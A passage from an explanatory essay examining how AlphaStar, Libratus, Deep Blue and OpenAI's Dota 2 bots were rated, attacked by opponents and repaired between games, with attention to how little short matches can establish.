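DeepMind gave each of the final agents' accounts a starting rating drawn at random from the estimated ratings of the middle agents. This saved the final agents from working their way up through weak opponents, but their starting ratings were based on an earlier program's results.

An inherited rating can distort a short test considerably. Suppose a win against an equally rated opponent adds 20 points and a loss subtracts 20, and a new version with a true strength of 6,000 inherits a rating of 5,500. Under the StarCraft II rating formula given below, it will win about 81% of its first games and gain around 12 points per game on average. The gains shrink as its rating rises and its opponents get harder, so after 30 games its rating will still be about 200 points too low. If the new version were weaker than the old one, the inherited rating would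 be too high.

Vinyals and colleagues avoided this by ignoring the rating that Battle.net displayed. They took the results of the 30 games and asked what rating would make those results most likely, using the probability model behind Blizzard's system:

$$P(\text{win against opponent } i) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right)$$

Here *r* is the program's rating, *r*ᵢ is the opponent's, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which converts the rating gap into a probability of winning. Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 568 points gives 84%. The calculation initially treated every possible rating as equally likely, so it did not use the middle agents' ratings.

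The old ratings still affected which opponents the final agents met, because Battle.net used them as starting points for matchmaking. The formula allows for weaker opponents by giving less credit for beating them, but such games are less informative. The final Protoss agent won 25 of its 30 games. If its opponents had all had the same rating, the formula would put the agent about 550 points above them. The agent was evidently stronger than its starting rating indicated, and much of its 6,275 rating is based on games it was strongly favoured to win.

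The researchers checked their method on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, compared with the average of 6,336 that Battle.net reported. This suggests that the calculation is sound for a player with a long record, but each final agent had played only 30 games.

### How much 30 games can establish

The final Terran and Zerg agents each won 18 of their 30 games, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 75%, so either agent could have been slightly worse than its opponents or much better. The interval for the Protoss agent's 25 wins is about 66% to 93%.

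In rating points, if all of the Terran agent's opponents had the same rating, 18 wins would put it about 145 points above them, with the interval running from roughly 110 points below them to 390 above. Its rating of 6,048 is therefore uncertain by around 250 points in either direction. Vinyals and colleagues say that Blizzard and professional players considered 60 games enough to reduce the uncertainty for a new professional-level player to below 50 points. By the formula above, 60 games between evenly matched players leave a standard error of about 90 points.

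Even allowing for the imprecision in their ratings, these agents were far stronger than most people on the ladder. If the Terran agent's true rating were 250 points lower, it would still be above about 99.7% of ranked players. The agents' exact order among the best players is uncertain.

The final agents lost 29 of their 90 games to people who were playing normally. Irpan recalls in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* that he had expected AlphaStar to beat everyone in blind games, and calls that prediction "rather decidedly wrong".

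Particular weaknesses are difficult to identify from those defeats because each agent met so few opponents of each race. The Terran agent, for example, played only eight games against Protoss and won four. If it had a serious weakness against one Protoss strategy, perhaps one or two opponents would have happened to use that strategy.

### Exploiter agents in place of human attackers

AlphaStar did face determined attackers during training, but they were other programs. For the version that played on the ladder, DeepMind trained three main agents, one for each race, alongside nine *exploiters*. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. DeepMind compares them to a friend who practises with a player to expose flaws in that player's game.

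Three of the nine, called main exploiters, trained against the main agents. Each began as a supervised agent that imitated people, then learned whatever strategies won. If an exploiter was winning less than a fifth of its games, it could practise against older, weaker copies of the main agents until it improved. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind's software froze a copy, added it to the league and reset the exploiter to its starting point so it could look for a different strategy. The main agents then had to learn to beat the frozen copy.

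The other six, called league exploiters, trained against every frozen player in the league in search of strategies that none of them could handle.

Software ran this cycle of exploit and repair before any person had played the final agents, and it appears to have worked. In a smaller experiment with one race and one map, Vinyals and colleagues trained leagues with and without exploiters. The main agents' Elo rating, another measure of playing strength, was 1,540 when they trained alone, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds of exploiter. As training went on in the full league, the main exploiters did worse against the league, and the main agents did better against a separate set of agents that followed particular human strategies and had not taken part in training.

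These results are evidence that weaknesses became harder to find by one method, trial and error by exploiters. The exploiters could play far more games than any group of people, so they were likely to find faults that take many attempts to uncover. Their strategies were often narrow. The researchers counted around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles among the league's Protoss players that involved at least one exploiter, compared with about 200 among the main agents alone. An exploiter could therefore beat a strong agent and still lose to a weak one.

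People look for weaknesses differently from the exploiters. The exploiters used the same learning method as the agents they attacked and started from the same imitation of human play, so strategies that were hard for one to discover were probably hard for the other. A person can watch a replay, see that an army always chases a transport, and build a plan around it in an afternoon. The league behind the January agents already included some agents trained to beat one specific competitor, and MaNa still found a way to confuse the agent he met, though it had trained for only a week.

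The exploiters' targets also kept changing. A main exploiter might have become less successful because the main agents were sounder, or because they were changing too quickly for an attacker that repeatedly had to start again. To find out whether the final checkpoint was sounder, DeepMind could have frozen it and trained a new attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving, as Timbers and colleagues later did with their version of AlphaZero. It could also have let people play the checkpoint openly and repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues report neither test.

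## Automatic overnight repair: Libratus in the 2017 poker match

Libratus was repeatedly attacked and repaired, much as AlphaStar was, but this happened during its match and the attackers were people. Four professionals looked for weaknesses by day, and each night software used a record of their bets to choose which parts of the program's strategy to extend.

### The match

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a form of poker for two players. Each player has two private cards, and both share five cards dealt face up. There is a round of betting before any shared cards appear, and another after the third, fourth and fifth. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. "No-limit" means that players can bet up to all their chips.

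Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in this game, played 120,000 hands against Libratus at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh from 11 to 30 January 2017. Both sides started every hand with $20,000 in chips, and the big blind was $100. To reduce the role of luck, the organisers split the professionals into two pairs. Libratus held the same cards against one member of a pair as the other member held against Libratus, so neither side could have better cards overall.

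The chips had no cash value, but the four players shared a prize pool of $200,000. According to Brown and Sandholm, each received $20,000 regardless of results, and the remaining $120,000 depended on how much better each player did than the worst of the four. Kim, who lost the least, earned about $75,000. A discovery that helped all four equally would therefore not have changed anyone's share.

Each evening both sides received the day's hands, including the cards the other side had folded, which poker players normally never see. The professionals pooled their discoveries, spent hours a day studying these records with software and outside helpers, and coordinated which bet sizes each of them would try against the program. They also chose the schedule and played on 20 consecutive days, which was probably wise because rest days would have given the supercomputer more time for repairs.

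Libratus won by 147 mbb/game and finished ahead of each professional. With a big blind of $100, that is $14.70 a hand, or about $1.77 million over the match. As with Pluribus, the test for luck assumes the hands are independent, which is doubtful because both sides were adapting.

### Gaps in the blueprint

The full game has far too many decision points for a computer to work through. In *Libratus*, a short paper on the program's design, Brown and Sandholm describe how they reduced the number to about 10^12. They treated similar hands alike in the later rounds and allowed only a few of the nearly 20,000 possible bets at each point. The program then played this smaller game against itself, gradually shifting towards the actions that would have done better. The result, called the blueprint, approximated an equilibrium strategy, one that no opponent can beat on average.

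Libratus played most of the first two betting rounds from the blueprint. When an opponent bet an amount that was not in the blueprint, the program rounded it to a nearby amount that was. Rounding $501 to $500 loses almost nothing, but an opponent can exploit rounding across a wide gap.

Suppose there is $200 in the pot, and the blueprint covers bets of $200 and $400 but nothing between them. A player bluffs with $300, holding a hand that can't win if the program calls. The program rounds the bet up to $400. A sound response to a $400 bluff is to call a third of the time, because the bluffer then wins $200 twice for every $400 lost and only breaks even. But this player is risking just $300, so the same response gives an average profit of

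$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \$200 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times \$300 \approx \$33.$$

The player can repeat the bluff with any weak hand for as long as the gap remains.

Rounding errors can be much larger in real programs. In one of Brown and Sandholm's experiments, the opponent in a small version of poker could choose among three bet sizes, but the program's precomputed strategy covered only two and rounded the third. The program was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/game when it rounded, and for 119 mbb/game when it instead computed a response to the actual bet during the hand.

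Libratus used this second method, live solving, from the third betting round onwards, and sometimes earlier. Each time the opponent bet, it worked out a new strategy for the rest of the hand that accounted for the exact amount. Brown and Sandholm expected live solving to do no better than the blueprint in most first- and second-round situations, because so much of the hand was still to come that the program would have had to simplify it heavily.

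Most of the rounding errors were therefore in the early betting. Sandholm told Carnegie Mellon University that the professionals made more aggressive moves early in the hand as the match went on, no doubt to avoid the later rounds, where the program had an advantage. The overnight software worked only on the first betting round, so more attacks in that round gave it more to work with.

### One night's repairs

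After play each day, the software collected the bets the four professionals made in the first betting round and expressed each as a fraction of the pot. It then chose three sizes to work on. Brown and Sandholm settled on three because their computers could typically handle that many with reasonable accuracy in 24 hours.

One of the three was simply the day's most common bet. To find the other two, the software scored the gaps between neighbouring sizes in the blueprint. If *A* and *B* are neighbours, every bet *x* between them added its distance from the nearer one:

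$$\text{score}(A, B) = \sum_{x} \min(x - A,\; B - x)$$

A gap could score highly because people bet into it often or because their bets were far from any size already covered.

Suppose that on Monday the professionals make 300 bets of 1.5 times the pot, like the $300 bet in the example above. The nearest covered sizes are 1 and 2, so each bet adds 0.5 to the gap's score, for a total of 150. They also make 800 bets of 0.6 times the pot, between the covered sizes of 0.5 and 0.75. Each of those adds only 0.1, for a total of 80. The wider gap takes priority even though fewer bets fell in it, because rounding distorts those bets more.

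The software did not add the professionals' exact bet. For each of the two highest-scoring gaps, it added a size between the neighbours:

$$\frac{A + B + 2AB}{A + B + 2}$$

With *A* = 1 and *B* = 2, the formula gives 1.4, or a $280 bet into a $200 pot. In the simple bluffing example, the formula gives the bet whose sound calling rate is halfway between those of its neighbours. The rate is 50% for a $200 bet, 33% for $400, and about 42% for $280.

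Overnight, the supercomputer calculated a strategy for the rest of the hand after each of the chosen bets. The three calculations ran in parallel, each on 196 machines. Sandholm told Carnegie Mellon University that the software patched the top three holes every night. According to Brown and Sandholm's paper, however, the software added a new bet size to the blueprint only if its calculation had reached "reasonable convergence" by morning, meaning that the strategy had more or less settled.

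On Tuesday the player tries the $300 bluff again. The program still rounds the bet, but now to $280, and it calls about 42% of the time, so the bluff loses about $8 on average instead of winning $33. The repair took one night, but the player had all of Monday to use the bluff.

Each addition stayed in the blueprint, so the gaps could only narrow. At three a night, there could be at most 57 additions over the 19 nights between days of play.

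The scoring rule measured how often people made a bet and how far that bet was from a covered size, but not whether the bet made money. Sandholm described the software as finding the holes that the professionals had "identified and exploited", yet it would also have repaired its response to a losing bet if they had made that bet often enough. It might not have repaired its response to a profitable bet that they used only a few times a day. The rule could not identify a weakness in the second betting round, or a poor response to a size already in the blueprint. Because Libratus made repairs overnight, a bet saved for the final day would not have led to one during the match.

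### Two ways of computing a response

To respond well to a bet, a player has to judge which hands the opponent would make it with. The software handled this differently for the day's most common bet than for the two gaps.

For the most common bet, Libratus's calculation assumed that an opponent who wanted to bet had to bet that amount, whether his hand was strong or weak. This *single-size* calculation suits an opponent who plays that way, but it could go badly wrong against someone who saves that size for strong hands. Libratus therefore used the result only against a player who had chosen that exact size the last eight times he had bet in the same situation. The professionals changed their bet sizes almost every day to stop the program from preparing for them, so this condition was seldom met and the calculation played little part in the match.

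For the gaps, the software also gave the opponent at least one standard bet size from the blueprint, so it could work out which hands a good player would bet at each size. It kept only the response to the new size, because the blueprint already had a better response to the standard bet. Libratus used this response against anyone who bet close to the new amount. By the end of the match, it played roughly half of its hands with strategies from these calculations.

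### Why Brown and Sandholm call this repair

A poker program can also learn from its opponents by building a model of how they play, finding their mistakes (folding too often, for example) and changing its own strategy to profit from them. But a strategy aimed at one opponent's mistakes departs from equilibrium, so other opponents, or the same one after a change of plan, can exploit it.

Brown and Sandholm used the professionals' bets only to decide which parts of the game to compute next. For those parts, they computed a strategy meant to work against any opponent. In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, Sandholm therefore calls the improvements "universal" and contrasts them with opponent modelling, which produces a strategy specific to one opponent. If Kim found a gap, the repair would also work against Les, or against someone who had never played in the match.

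Sandholm and Brown (2017) went further in *Science AMA Series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, where they said that the program did not look at statistics of its opponents. It did ignore their cards, even after they had been revealed, and the time they took to decide. But the nightly software counted their bet sizes, and the eight-bet condition required a record of each player's recent habits. Brown and Sandholm are more careful in their paper, where they describe the single-size calculation as riskier and "even exploitative", and say that Libratus avoided exploiting its opponents only "to a first approximation".

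The word "universal" also needs some qualification, because the overnight calculation assumed that both players had followed the blueprint up to the new bet. This assumption cannot be wrong for the first action of a hand, since no play comes before it, and theory limits how exploitable the result can be. After an earlier raise, that limit is not guaranteed, because real opponents may hold different hands from those the blueprint predicts.

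Brown and Sandholm's experiments with small poker games show that a newly computed strategy can be easier to beat than the one it replaces. They tried a calculation with the same assumption in the final betting round of three games. It reduced exploitability from 91.3 to 5.5 mbb/game in one game and from 346 to 79 in another, but increased it from 41 to 397 in the third. These figures don't apply directly to the overnight software, which worked on a different betting round and had an extra safeguard in its mixed-size form. If the software did introduce a new weakness, the professionals would have had to find it themselves.

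### Changes that were not updates

Only the nightly additions changed Libratus between sessions, but players could easily have mistaken two features of its ordinary play for updates.

First, the program varied its bet sizes at random. When it began live solving in a hand, it raised or lowered all the sizes it was considering by a random percentage between 0 and 8%, so a planned bet of $500 could become anything from $460 to $540. It used a new random shift in the next hand. A player comparing Tuesday's bets with Monday's would have seen different sizes even if nobody had changed the program overnight.

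Live solving could be just as misleading. If a professional tried a strange bet in the third betting round, Libratus could compute a good response the first time it faced that bet, and a frozen version would have done the same on every day of the match. The professional might naturally have concluded that the program had learned from an earlier hand.

Two smaller features slightly blur the distinction between updates and ordinary play. The record used for the eight-bet condition carried information about a player from one hand to later ones, so Libratus was adapting slightly to individuals even during the day. It also switched between several blueprints according to which side acted first and how the professionals were opening their hands. If the switching depended on their habits over many hands, it was another small form of adaptation.

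### What the players noticed

According to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros*, Libratus led for the first three days, but by the end of the sixth the professionals had closed the gap to within $50,000. "We were feeling really confident!" Les recalled. Libratus had already had five nights to make repairs, but these had not stopped the professionals from narrowing its lead.

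That night they studied the hands and settled on a plan that Kim called crazy. They would reraise no matter what cards they held. Les said they had reason to believe that a particular size of reraise would work well against the program, but they used it all day and lost heavily.

Engadget credits the overnight repairs with keeping such attacks from working for long. The repairs can't fully explain why the professionals' plan to reraise with every hand failed on the first day they tried it, because the software chose its repairs after play had finished. An earlier repair might have covered the bet size they picked, if they had already been testing it. But the plan also required putting a lot of money in with bad cards, which should lose to a sound opponent even without repairs. Les and Kim conceded that they had also been unlucky.

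After 56,732 hands, Libratus was $693,531 ahead. Chou said the program got better every day and was "like a tougher version of us", according to Carnegie Mellon University's report from that stage of the match, relayed in Slashdot's *An AI Is Finally Trouncing The World's Best Poker Players*.

The overnight software could have caused what Chou complained of, with weaknesses vanishing from one day to the next. Each evening, the professionals and the software worked from the same records. While the players planned how to beat the version they had just faced, the supercomputer changed it in the places where their betting had been most unusual, so by morning their plan was for an outdated version.

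Luck could also have produced the same experience. Brown and Sandholm's significance figure implies that the result of a single hand typically varied by about 14 big blinds. If the professionals used a bet 200 times in a day, luck could easily have shifted their average result by one big blind per hand. People who search a day's records for bets that did well will find some that were merely lucky, and those will usually do worse the next day, even against a frozen program.

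The players also found it hard to tell whether the program had changed. Online, they normally use displays that show statistics about an opponent's play, but in Pittsburgh they had to wait until the evening to see the numbers. "Is it folding less? We were never sure," McAulay told Engadget. He said they had lost a lot of money by continuing with a doubtful plan until they could check the day's hands.

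Some of the players thought that Libratus was playing differently against each of them, and others that it was adapting to their styles during play. Engadget reports that both theories were wrong, and Sandholm rejected the idea that the program was working out how to counter individual players. A commenter on Slashdot thought that Chou's description sounded like nightly patches to remove exploits, and was waiting to see weaknesses disappear "without any human intervention".

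After the match, Sandholm answered the speculation by telling Carnegie Mellon University that an algorithm had analysed the holes the professionals found, ranked them by priority and patched them on the supercomputer. The developers had made their decisions earlier, when they chose the scoring rule, the number of repairs and the betting round to repair. In his account, they did not read the day's hands to decide what to fix. The paper doesn't specify whether software or a person judged each morning that a calculation had converged. If a person did, that would have left room for some human discretion, though much less than rewriting the strategy by hand.

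### How much the repairs contributed

Brown and Sandholm measured how much live solving helped Libratus by playing it against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program, which had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The blueprint alone was roughly even with Baby Tartanian8, losing by 8 mbb/game with a margin of error of 15. With live solving as used in the match, Libratus won by 63 mbb/game, with a margin of error of 28.

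They report no equivalent test of the nightly repairs. They could have run the blueprints from the first and last mornings against the same opponents. Baby Tartanian8 would have been a poor choice of opponent because it bet only sizes from a fixed list, and so would seldom have bet the amounts that the repairs covered. Better opponents would have been free to bet any amount and had a reason to look for weaknesses, such as the professionals themselves or an attacking program like the one Lisý and Bowling built.

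The available figures measure how much Libratus used the repairs, but not how much they improved its play. The repairs affected roughly half of its hands. Computing them took about 3 million core-hours, as much as live solving and half as much as the original blueprint. But if the old rounded responses were already nearly right, the repairs could have improved its play very little.

The match result doesn't show whether Libratus needed the repairs to win, because the professionals never played a version without them. If the repairs added 20 mbb/game on average, Libratus would still have won by about 127 mbb/game without them, but if they added 150, it would have narrowly lost.

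### What beat the professionals

The four professionals faced as many as 20 versions of Libratus, with an average of 6,000 hands per version, or 1,500 per player, before the program could change again. The final version, which most people would call the finished Libratus, played for one day, and the professionals had the least time to attack it. The match therefore can't establish how well any one version would have withstood determined study.

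The match does show that Libratus, combined with its updating rule, a supercomputer and a night between sessions, could stay ahead of these four people for 20 days. This is a substantial result because the professionals had full records of the program's play and every reason to look for weaknesses, and they still lost by a wide margin. But the combination depended on opponents who revealed their exploits by using them often.

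Nobody has since tested the finished program in public by freezing it and inviting specialists to attack it. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play this form of poker for money. When a Reddit user asked them about a match against DeepStack, a rival program from the University of Alberta, they replied that further matches against other programs would be expensive and that they did not see the point.

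Comparing Libratus with Claudico, an earlier program by Sandholm's group, does not show how much overnight repair helped. Les, Kim and two other professionals beat Claudico in 2015, and Les and Kim lost to Libratus, its successor, two years later. Even if Claudico stayed frozen throughout its match, overnight repair was not the only change, since Libratus also had a new blueprint and much better live solving.

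The developers had also removed at least one of Claudico's weaknesses before Libratus played a hand. Claudico dropped any action that its strategy called for only rarely. For example, a program's strategy might call for opening with a call instead of a raise with 6% of its bad hands and 4% of its good ones. If the program drops every action below 5%, it will make that call only with bad hands, and an observant opponent will know that its hand is bad. Between the two matches, people found this fault and designed a fix, which was for Libratus to drop an action only if it was rare with every possible hand.

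## Changes made by developers between games and events

People designed the repair to Claudico between two matches, and developers can also change a program between the games of a single match. When they do, the human player faces both the program and its developers. Libratus's overnight software could only add bet sizes to one betting round, but a developer can change any part of a program after a single loss. A developer can also ask an expert why a move was bad, or leave a known fault alone because a hurried fix might do more harm.

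### Deep Blue in 1996

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played two six-game matches against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. He lost the opening game of the first match, in Philadelphia in February 1996, then won three games and drew two.

IBM could replace any of the hardware or software at any time, even during a game, according to *Rules*, its published summary of the terms. Any work in the playing hall had to wait until it was not Kasparov's turn to move. The operator had to give the arbiter a printout of each game within an hour of its end.

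The Deep Blue team was allowed to patch holes in the program between games but apparently made little use of this freedom. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview held three weeks after the match, team member Murray Campbell said they had not patched any because there was too little time to test a change properly. When the interviewer mentioned news reports that the team had tinkered with the program after the first game, Campbell replied only that this had no influence on the second game, so the program may not have been strictly frozen.

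Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) write in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that Kasparov studied the program's play after his defeat, found weaknesses and used them. Most observers thought he was getting stronger as the match went on. Joseph Hoane, a programmer on the team, was less sure that Kasparov would have kept improving, since he might have learned all he could in six games. Campbell replied that the team could have started changing the program too.

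### The 1997 rematch

The two sides met again in New York in May 1997. In the 15 months between the matches, the team designed a new chess chip and doubled the machine's speed. They spent even more effort on its evaluation function, which judges how good a position is. Sadler (2024) reports in *Deep Blue rediscovered* that the function grew from 6,400 features to 8,000.

*What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (New York Times, 1997) describes how grandmasters helped improve the program. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who joined the team full-time in August 1996, played position after position against the machine and filled notebooks with its mistakes. He noticed, for example, that it always exchanged pawns too early when the exchange would open a file (a column of the board) for its rook. The machine needed to give the rook credit for standing on that file before it opened. Hoane turned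 such observations into code. Three more grandmasters worked on the openings in the last two months. The team's list of planned improvements included ways to disguise the computer's strategy on the board, which would make it harder for an opponent to study.

Yergin (2005), in *A Blast from the past*, copied the rules for the rematch into a chess forum. These rules again let IBM replace hardware or software during play, but required that any work in the playing hall be absolutely necessary. They set no limit on changes between games and no longer mentioned the printout for the arbiter. IBM described its 1996 rules as condensed from a longer contract, so the contracts themselves may have contained more.

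The team made at least one change during the match. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov was winning, Deep Blue played a move that lost at once instead of one that would have prolonged the game. In the forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt first dismissed the idea that a bug was responsible, but changed his mind after another member quoted *Behind Deep Blue*, by the machine's designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu. According to the quoted passages, the same bug had made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training match, and had troubled the team for over a month. Hoane fixed it on the night after the first game.

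Kasparov could hardly have exploited this fault, because he had no way to trigger it. The fix still mattered to him, because he was trying to learn how the machine played. In a later account of the match, quoted by Sadler, he describes using the first few games to get a sense of Deep Blue's strengths and tendencies. The strange move was part of the evidence from the first game, but the developers had fixed its cause by the second.

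### What Kasparov objected to

Kasparov lost the second game, and one move made him suspect that a person had intervened. He expected Deep Blue to make a queen move that seemed to win a pawn. Instead, it moved a bishop, which kept his pieces shut in.

The machine's records support a simpler explanation. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of its usual three because the queen move looked worse as the search went deeper. Hyatt reproduces the log, in which the computer ranks the queen move first until it has searched 11 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and then switches to the bishop move. A later chess program, Crafty, made the same switch in under half a minute.

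This is good evidence that the move came from the machine's own search. But no one can tell from the log of one move whether the program had changed since the day before. To find out, Kasparov would have needed a list of the changes or a saved copy of each version.

In a magazine article that Schaeffer and Plaat quote, Kasparov complained that IBM controlled the site and had still not given him the complete printouts he had asked for. He also took responsibility for accepting the conditions. He told the New York Times that he knew his own mistakes, but added, "I don't know what the computer did wrong or right."

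Kasparov challenged IBM to a third match of ten games over 20 days, under an independent organiser. He wanted to see the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against someone else, with his representative present. The logs would have helped him prepare only if IBM then left the program unchanged. His published challenge did not ask IBM to do this, and the Deep Blue team would not commit to another match.

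### Did the changes between games matter?

Kasparov scored four points from the last five games in 1996, when the team made few or no changes. In 1997 he won the first game but scored only one and a half points from the remaining five. One possible explanation is that he could learn to beat an unchanged machine, but not one whose developers were repairing it overnight.

The games of Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue don't show that changes made between games decided the result. Deep Blue was already much stronger than in 1996 when the match began, because of changes made beforehand. Kasparov also made serious mistakes. He resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed to be a draw, missed at least one win in the fourth, and lost the sixth after a well-known opening blunder on his seventh move. If he had drawn the second game and the other results had stayed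 the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

The only recorded repair fixed a bug that did not cause the first-game loss, because Deep Blue was already losing when the bug occurred. The team may have made other repairs, but without knowing what they were, nobody can separate their effect from the effects of Kasparov's errors and the improvements made before the match.

Kasparov's camp and Deep Blue's agree that he was playing against the people behind the machine. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, describes the format as a machine and humans against a human, with a team altering the machine between games. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* reports Hsu's view that the real contest was between one outstanding man and the men who programmed the machine.

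### OpenAI's one-on-one bot in August 2017

Two years before the Arena, OpenAI built a bot for one-against-one games of Dota 2. The bot played several professionals during the week of The International, and OpenAI kept changing it between their visits. This table is drawn from OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), which gives an unusually detailed account of that week.

| August 2017 | Version of the bot | Result |
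|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 | Monday's version | Beat Blitz 3–0, Pajkatt 2–1 and CC&C 3–0 |
| Wednesday 9 | More training, including a new set of items; Monday's version used for the first wave of creeps | Beat Arteezy 10–0 |
| Thursday 10 | New model for blocking creeps, and more training | Beat Sumail 6–0 |
| Thursday 10 | Wednesday's version again | Lost to Sumail 1–2 |
| Friday 11 | A newer version, which won 60% of its games against Thursday's | Beat Dendi 2–0 |

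Pajkatt won his game on Monday by buying a magic wand, which restores health, unusually early. He drew the bot into fights that it seemed likely to win, then healed himself. The bot was generally very good at judging fights, but it had never played against anyone with an early wand. The developers therefore added his item choices to the list that the bot could use in training, so that it would face an early wand when it played against itself.

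OpenAI's developers made this repair in response to a single defeat. They could see why Pajkatt had won, and did not have to wait for other players to copy him. By contrast, the rule for choosing Libratus's repairs would probably have excluded a bet that a professional had made only once.

At about 1 p.m. on Wednesday, the developers tested the latest version and found that it lost a lot of health in the first wave of creeps. They considered going back to an older version, then noticed that the new one played superbly after that wave. It had learned to take early damage as bait, which drew other copies of the bot into attacking it. With further self-play the bot eventually learned to counter the bait, but the developers had no time to wait for this. Instead, they combined the two versions, using Monday's for the first wave and the new one for the rest of the game. They finished 20 minutes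 before Arteezy arrived at 4 p.m., and he lost ten games to the combined version.

Another team with the same test games might have gone back to Monday's version, and Arteezy would have met a weaker opponent.

### Sumail against two versions

On Monday, all three professionals predicted that Sumail, whom OpenAI described as the top one-on-one player, would work out how to beat the bot. On Wednesday, Arteezy thought Sumail could work out the version that Arteezy had just played. On Thursday, Sumail lost 6–0 to a version that none of these players had seen, and called the bot unbeatable. Because the version was new to them, his loss did not prove their predictions wrong. He won two games out of three against Wednesday's version, much as Arteezy had predicted.

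Sumail is one of the few people to have played an old and a new version on the same day in public matches, but his results don't prove that the newer version was harder for him to beat. If the versions were equally strong and his chance of winning never changed, two wins in nine games would both fall in the last three about one time in 12. He also played the older version after six games of practice against the newer one.

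OpenAI's comparison suggests that practice or luck played some part. OpenAI estimated that the changes between Wednesday and Thursday raised the bot's TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo, by three points. On the scale it later used for OpenAI Five, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games, so a lead of three would mean winning about 62%. If the 2017 scale was similar, the improvement alone would not make a swing from 0–6 to 2–1 likely.

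OpenAI also let visitors to The International play more than 1,000 games against the bot, using any means they liked. They found three ways to win:

- **Creep pulling.** A player repeatedly attracted the enemy creeps as they appeared, until dozens were following him around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell to the player's own creeps.
- **Early speed.** A player bought two cheap items, orb of venom and wind lace, which made him much faster than the bot at the start. He used the advantage to get a first kill, then had to turn it into a second.
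- **Early spells.** A very accurate player could kill the bot at the start by landing three to five damaging spells in quick succession.

When Sumail called the bot "unbeatable", he was therefore describing how it had played against him that day. OpenAI wrote that it could fix these weaknesses in much the same way as the one Pajkatt had found, but by then it was concentrating on the five-player game.

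Public accounts of the result omit most of these details. OpenAI's announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), describes a single bot that had been undefeated against top professionals over the previous week. Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion* names the 10 August version and adds that the same version beat Dendi the next day. OpenAI's timeline suggests that a newer version beat Dendi, since it compares the 11 August bot with its predecessor.

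### OpenAI Five loses and wins

OpenAI Five's public matches took place over eight months, with much larger changes between them.

| Date | Opponent | Result | Program and game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four of them current or former professionals | Won 2–1 | About 44 million parameters; five invulnerable couriers |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Lost | About 44 million parameters; one courier, which could be killed |
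| 23 August 2018 | A team of Chinese stars | Lost | As the day before |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 | About 159 million parameters; one courier; newer version of Dota 2 |

OpenAI (2018) reports that in the first of these matches, the Benchmark, its program chose its own heroes for games one and two and won both in under 25 minutes. For game three, the audience chose the program's heroes and deliberately gave it a bad combination. The program estimated its chance of winning at 95% before game one, 76.2% before game two and 2.9% before game three, which it lost. It played all three games on one afternoon against the same people, so the choice of heroes was enough to make it likely to lose.

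The two defeats at The International, 17 days after the Benchmark, are difficult to interpret. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), a third party provided the hero line-ups, and the opponents were much better than those at the Benchmark.

The rules had also changed. A courier carries items from the base to a hero. At the Benchmark, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which brought a constant supply of healing items and let the program's heroes keep attacking without returning to base to recover. At The International, each team had one courier, and the enemy could kill it. OpenAI had been training the program with this rule for only six days by the second defeat.

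Berner and colleagues report that in the days before The International, the developers also moved the program to a new version of Dota 2, which added items and abilities. They also removed some observations they labelled "cheating". OpenAI did not believe the courier rule had caused the defeats, and thought the program needed more training and bug fixes. It may have been right, since the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. But the opponents, heroes, rules and program were all different, so two games weren't enough to determine the cause.

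The program's two straight wins over OG are also weak evidence on their own, because a team evenly matched with OG would win both games a quarter of the time. OpenAI's tests between versions are much stronger evidence that the program had improved since August. They don't show which of the many changes was responsible, or how paiN Gaming would have done against the new version.

### How surgery kept one program going

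OpenAI had usually trained each major revision from scratch. This would have been too slow for OpenAI Five, so the developers used a method called surgery to carry its parameters over from one revision to the next.

In the simplest case, the network gets bigger but the game stays the same. Berner and colleagues then required the new policy to give every action the same probability as the old one, whatever the program observed:

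$$\hat{\pi}(o) = \pi(o) \quad \text{for every observation history } o$$

Suppose that one layer of the network turns its input *x* into *W*₁*x* + *b*₁, and the next multiplies this by *W*₂ and adds *b*₂. The developers want to add units to the first layer. They give the new units random incoming weights *R* and random offsets *r*, but set all their outgoing weights to zero. The result is

$$W_2(W_1x + b_1) + 0\,(Rx + r) + b_2,$$

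which is exactly what the old network produced. At first, the new units have no effect on play. Further training can then change the zeros and put the units to use. If the outgoing weights had been random too, they would have sent noise through the rest of the network. The program would have played badly, and the large corrections that followed would have destroyed what it had learned.

The developers could also split part of the network in two. An early version used the same output to decide where a hero should move and where it should place a ward, and the hero often seemed to drop wards in the direction it was walking. The developers made two copies of that output with identical parameters, one for each decision, and training could then change each copy separately.

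A new version of Dota 2 was harder to handle because its new items and abilities kept the old and new AI programs from matching exactly. The developers matched them as closely as they could and trained the new one from there. Some of these changes failed, and the developers had to undo them.

### One name, many programs

A successful operation on the network alone does not change how the program plays at first, but differences appear as training continues. On 26 August 2018, three days after the second defeat at The International, the developers doubled the size of the component that carries information from one moment of the game to the next, which raised the number of parameters from about 44 million to 157 million. In December they let the program control buyback, which returns a dead hero to the game for a price.

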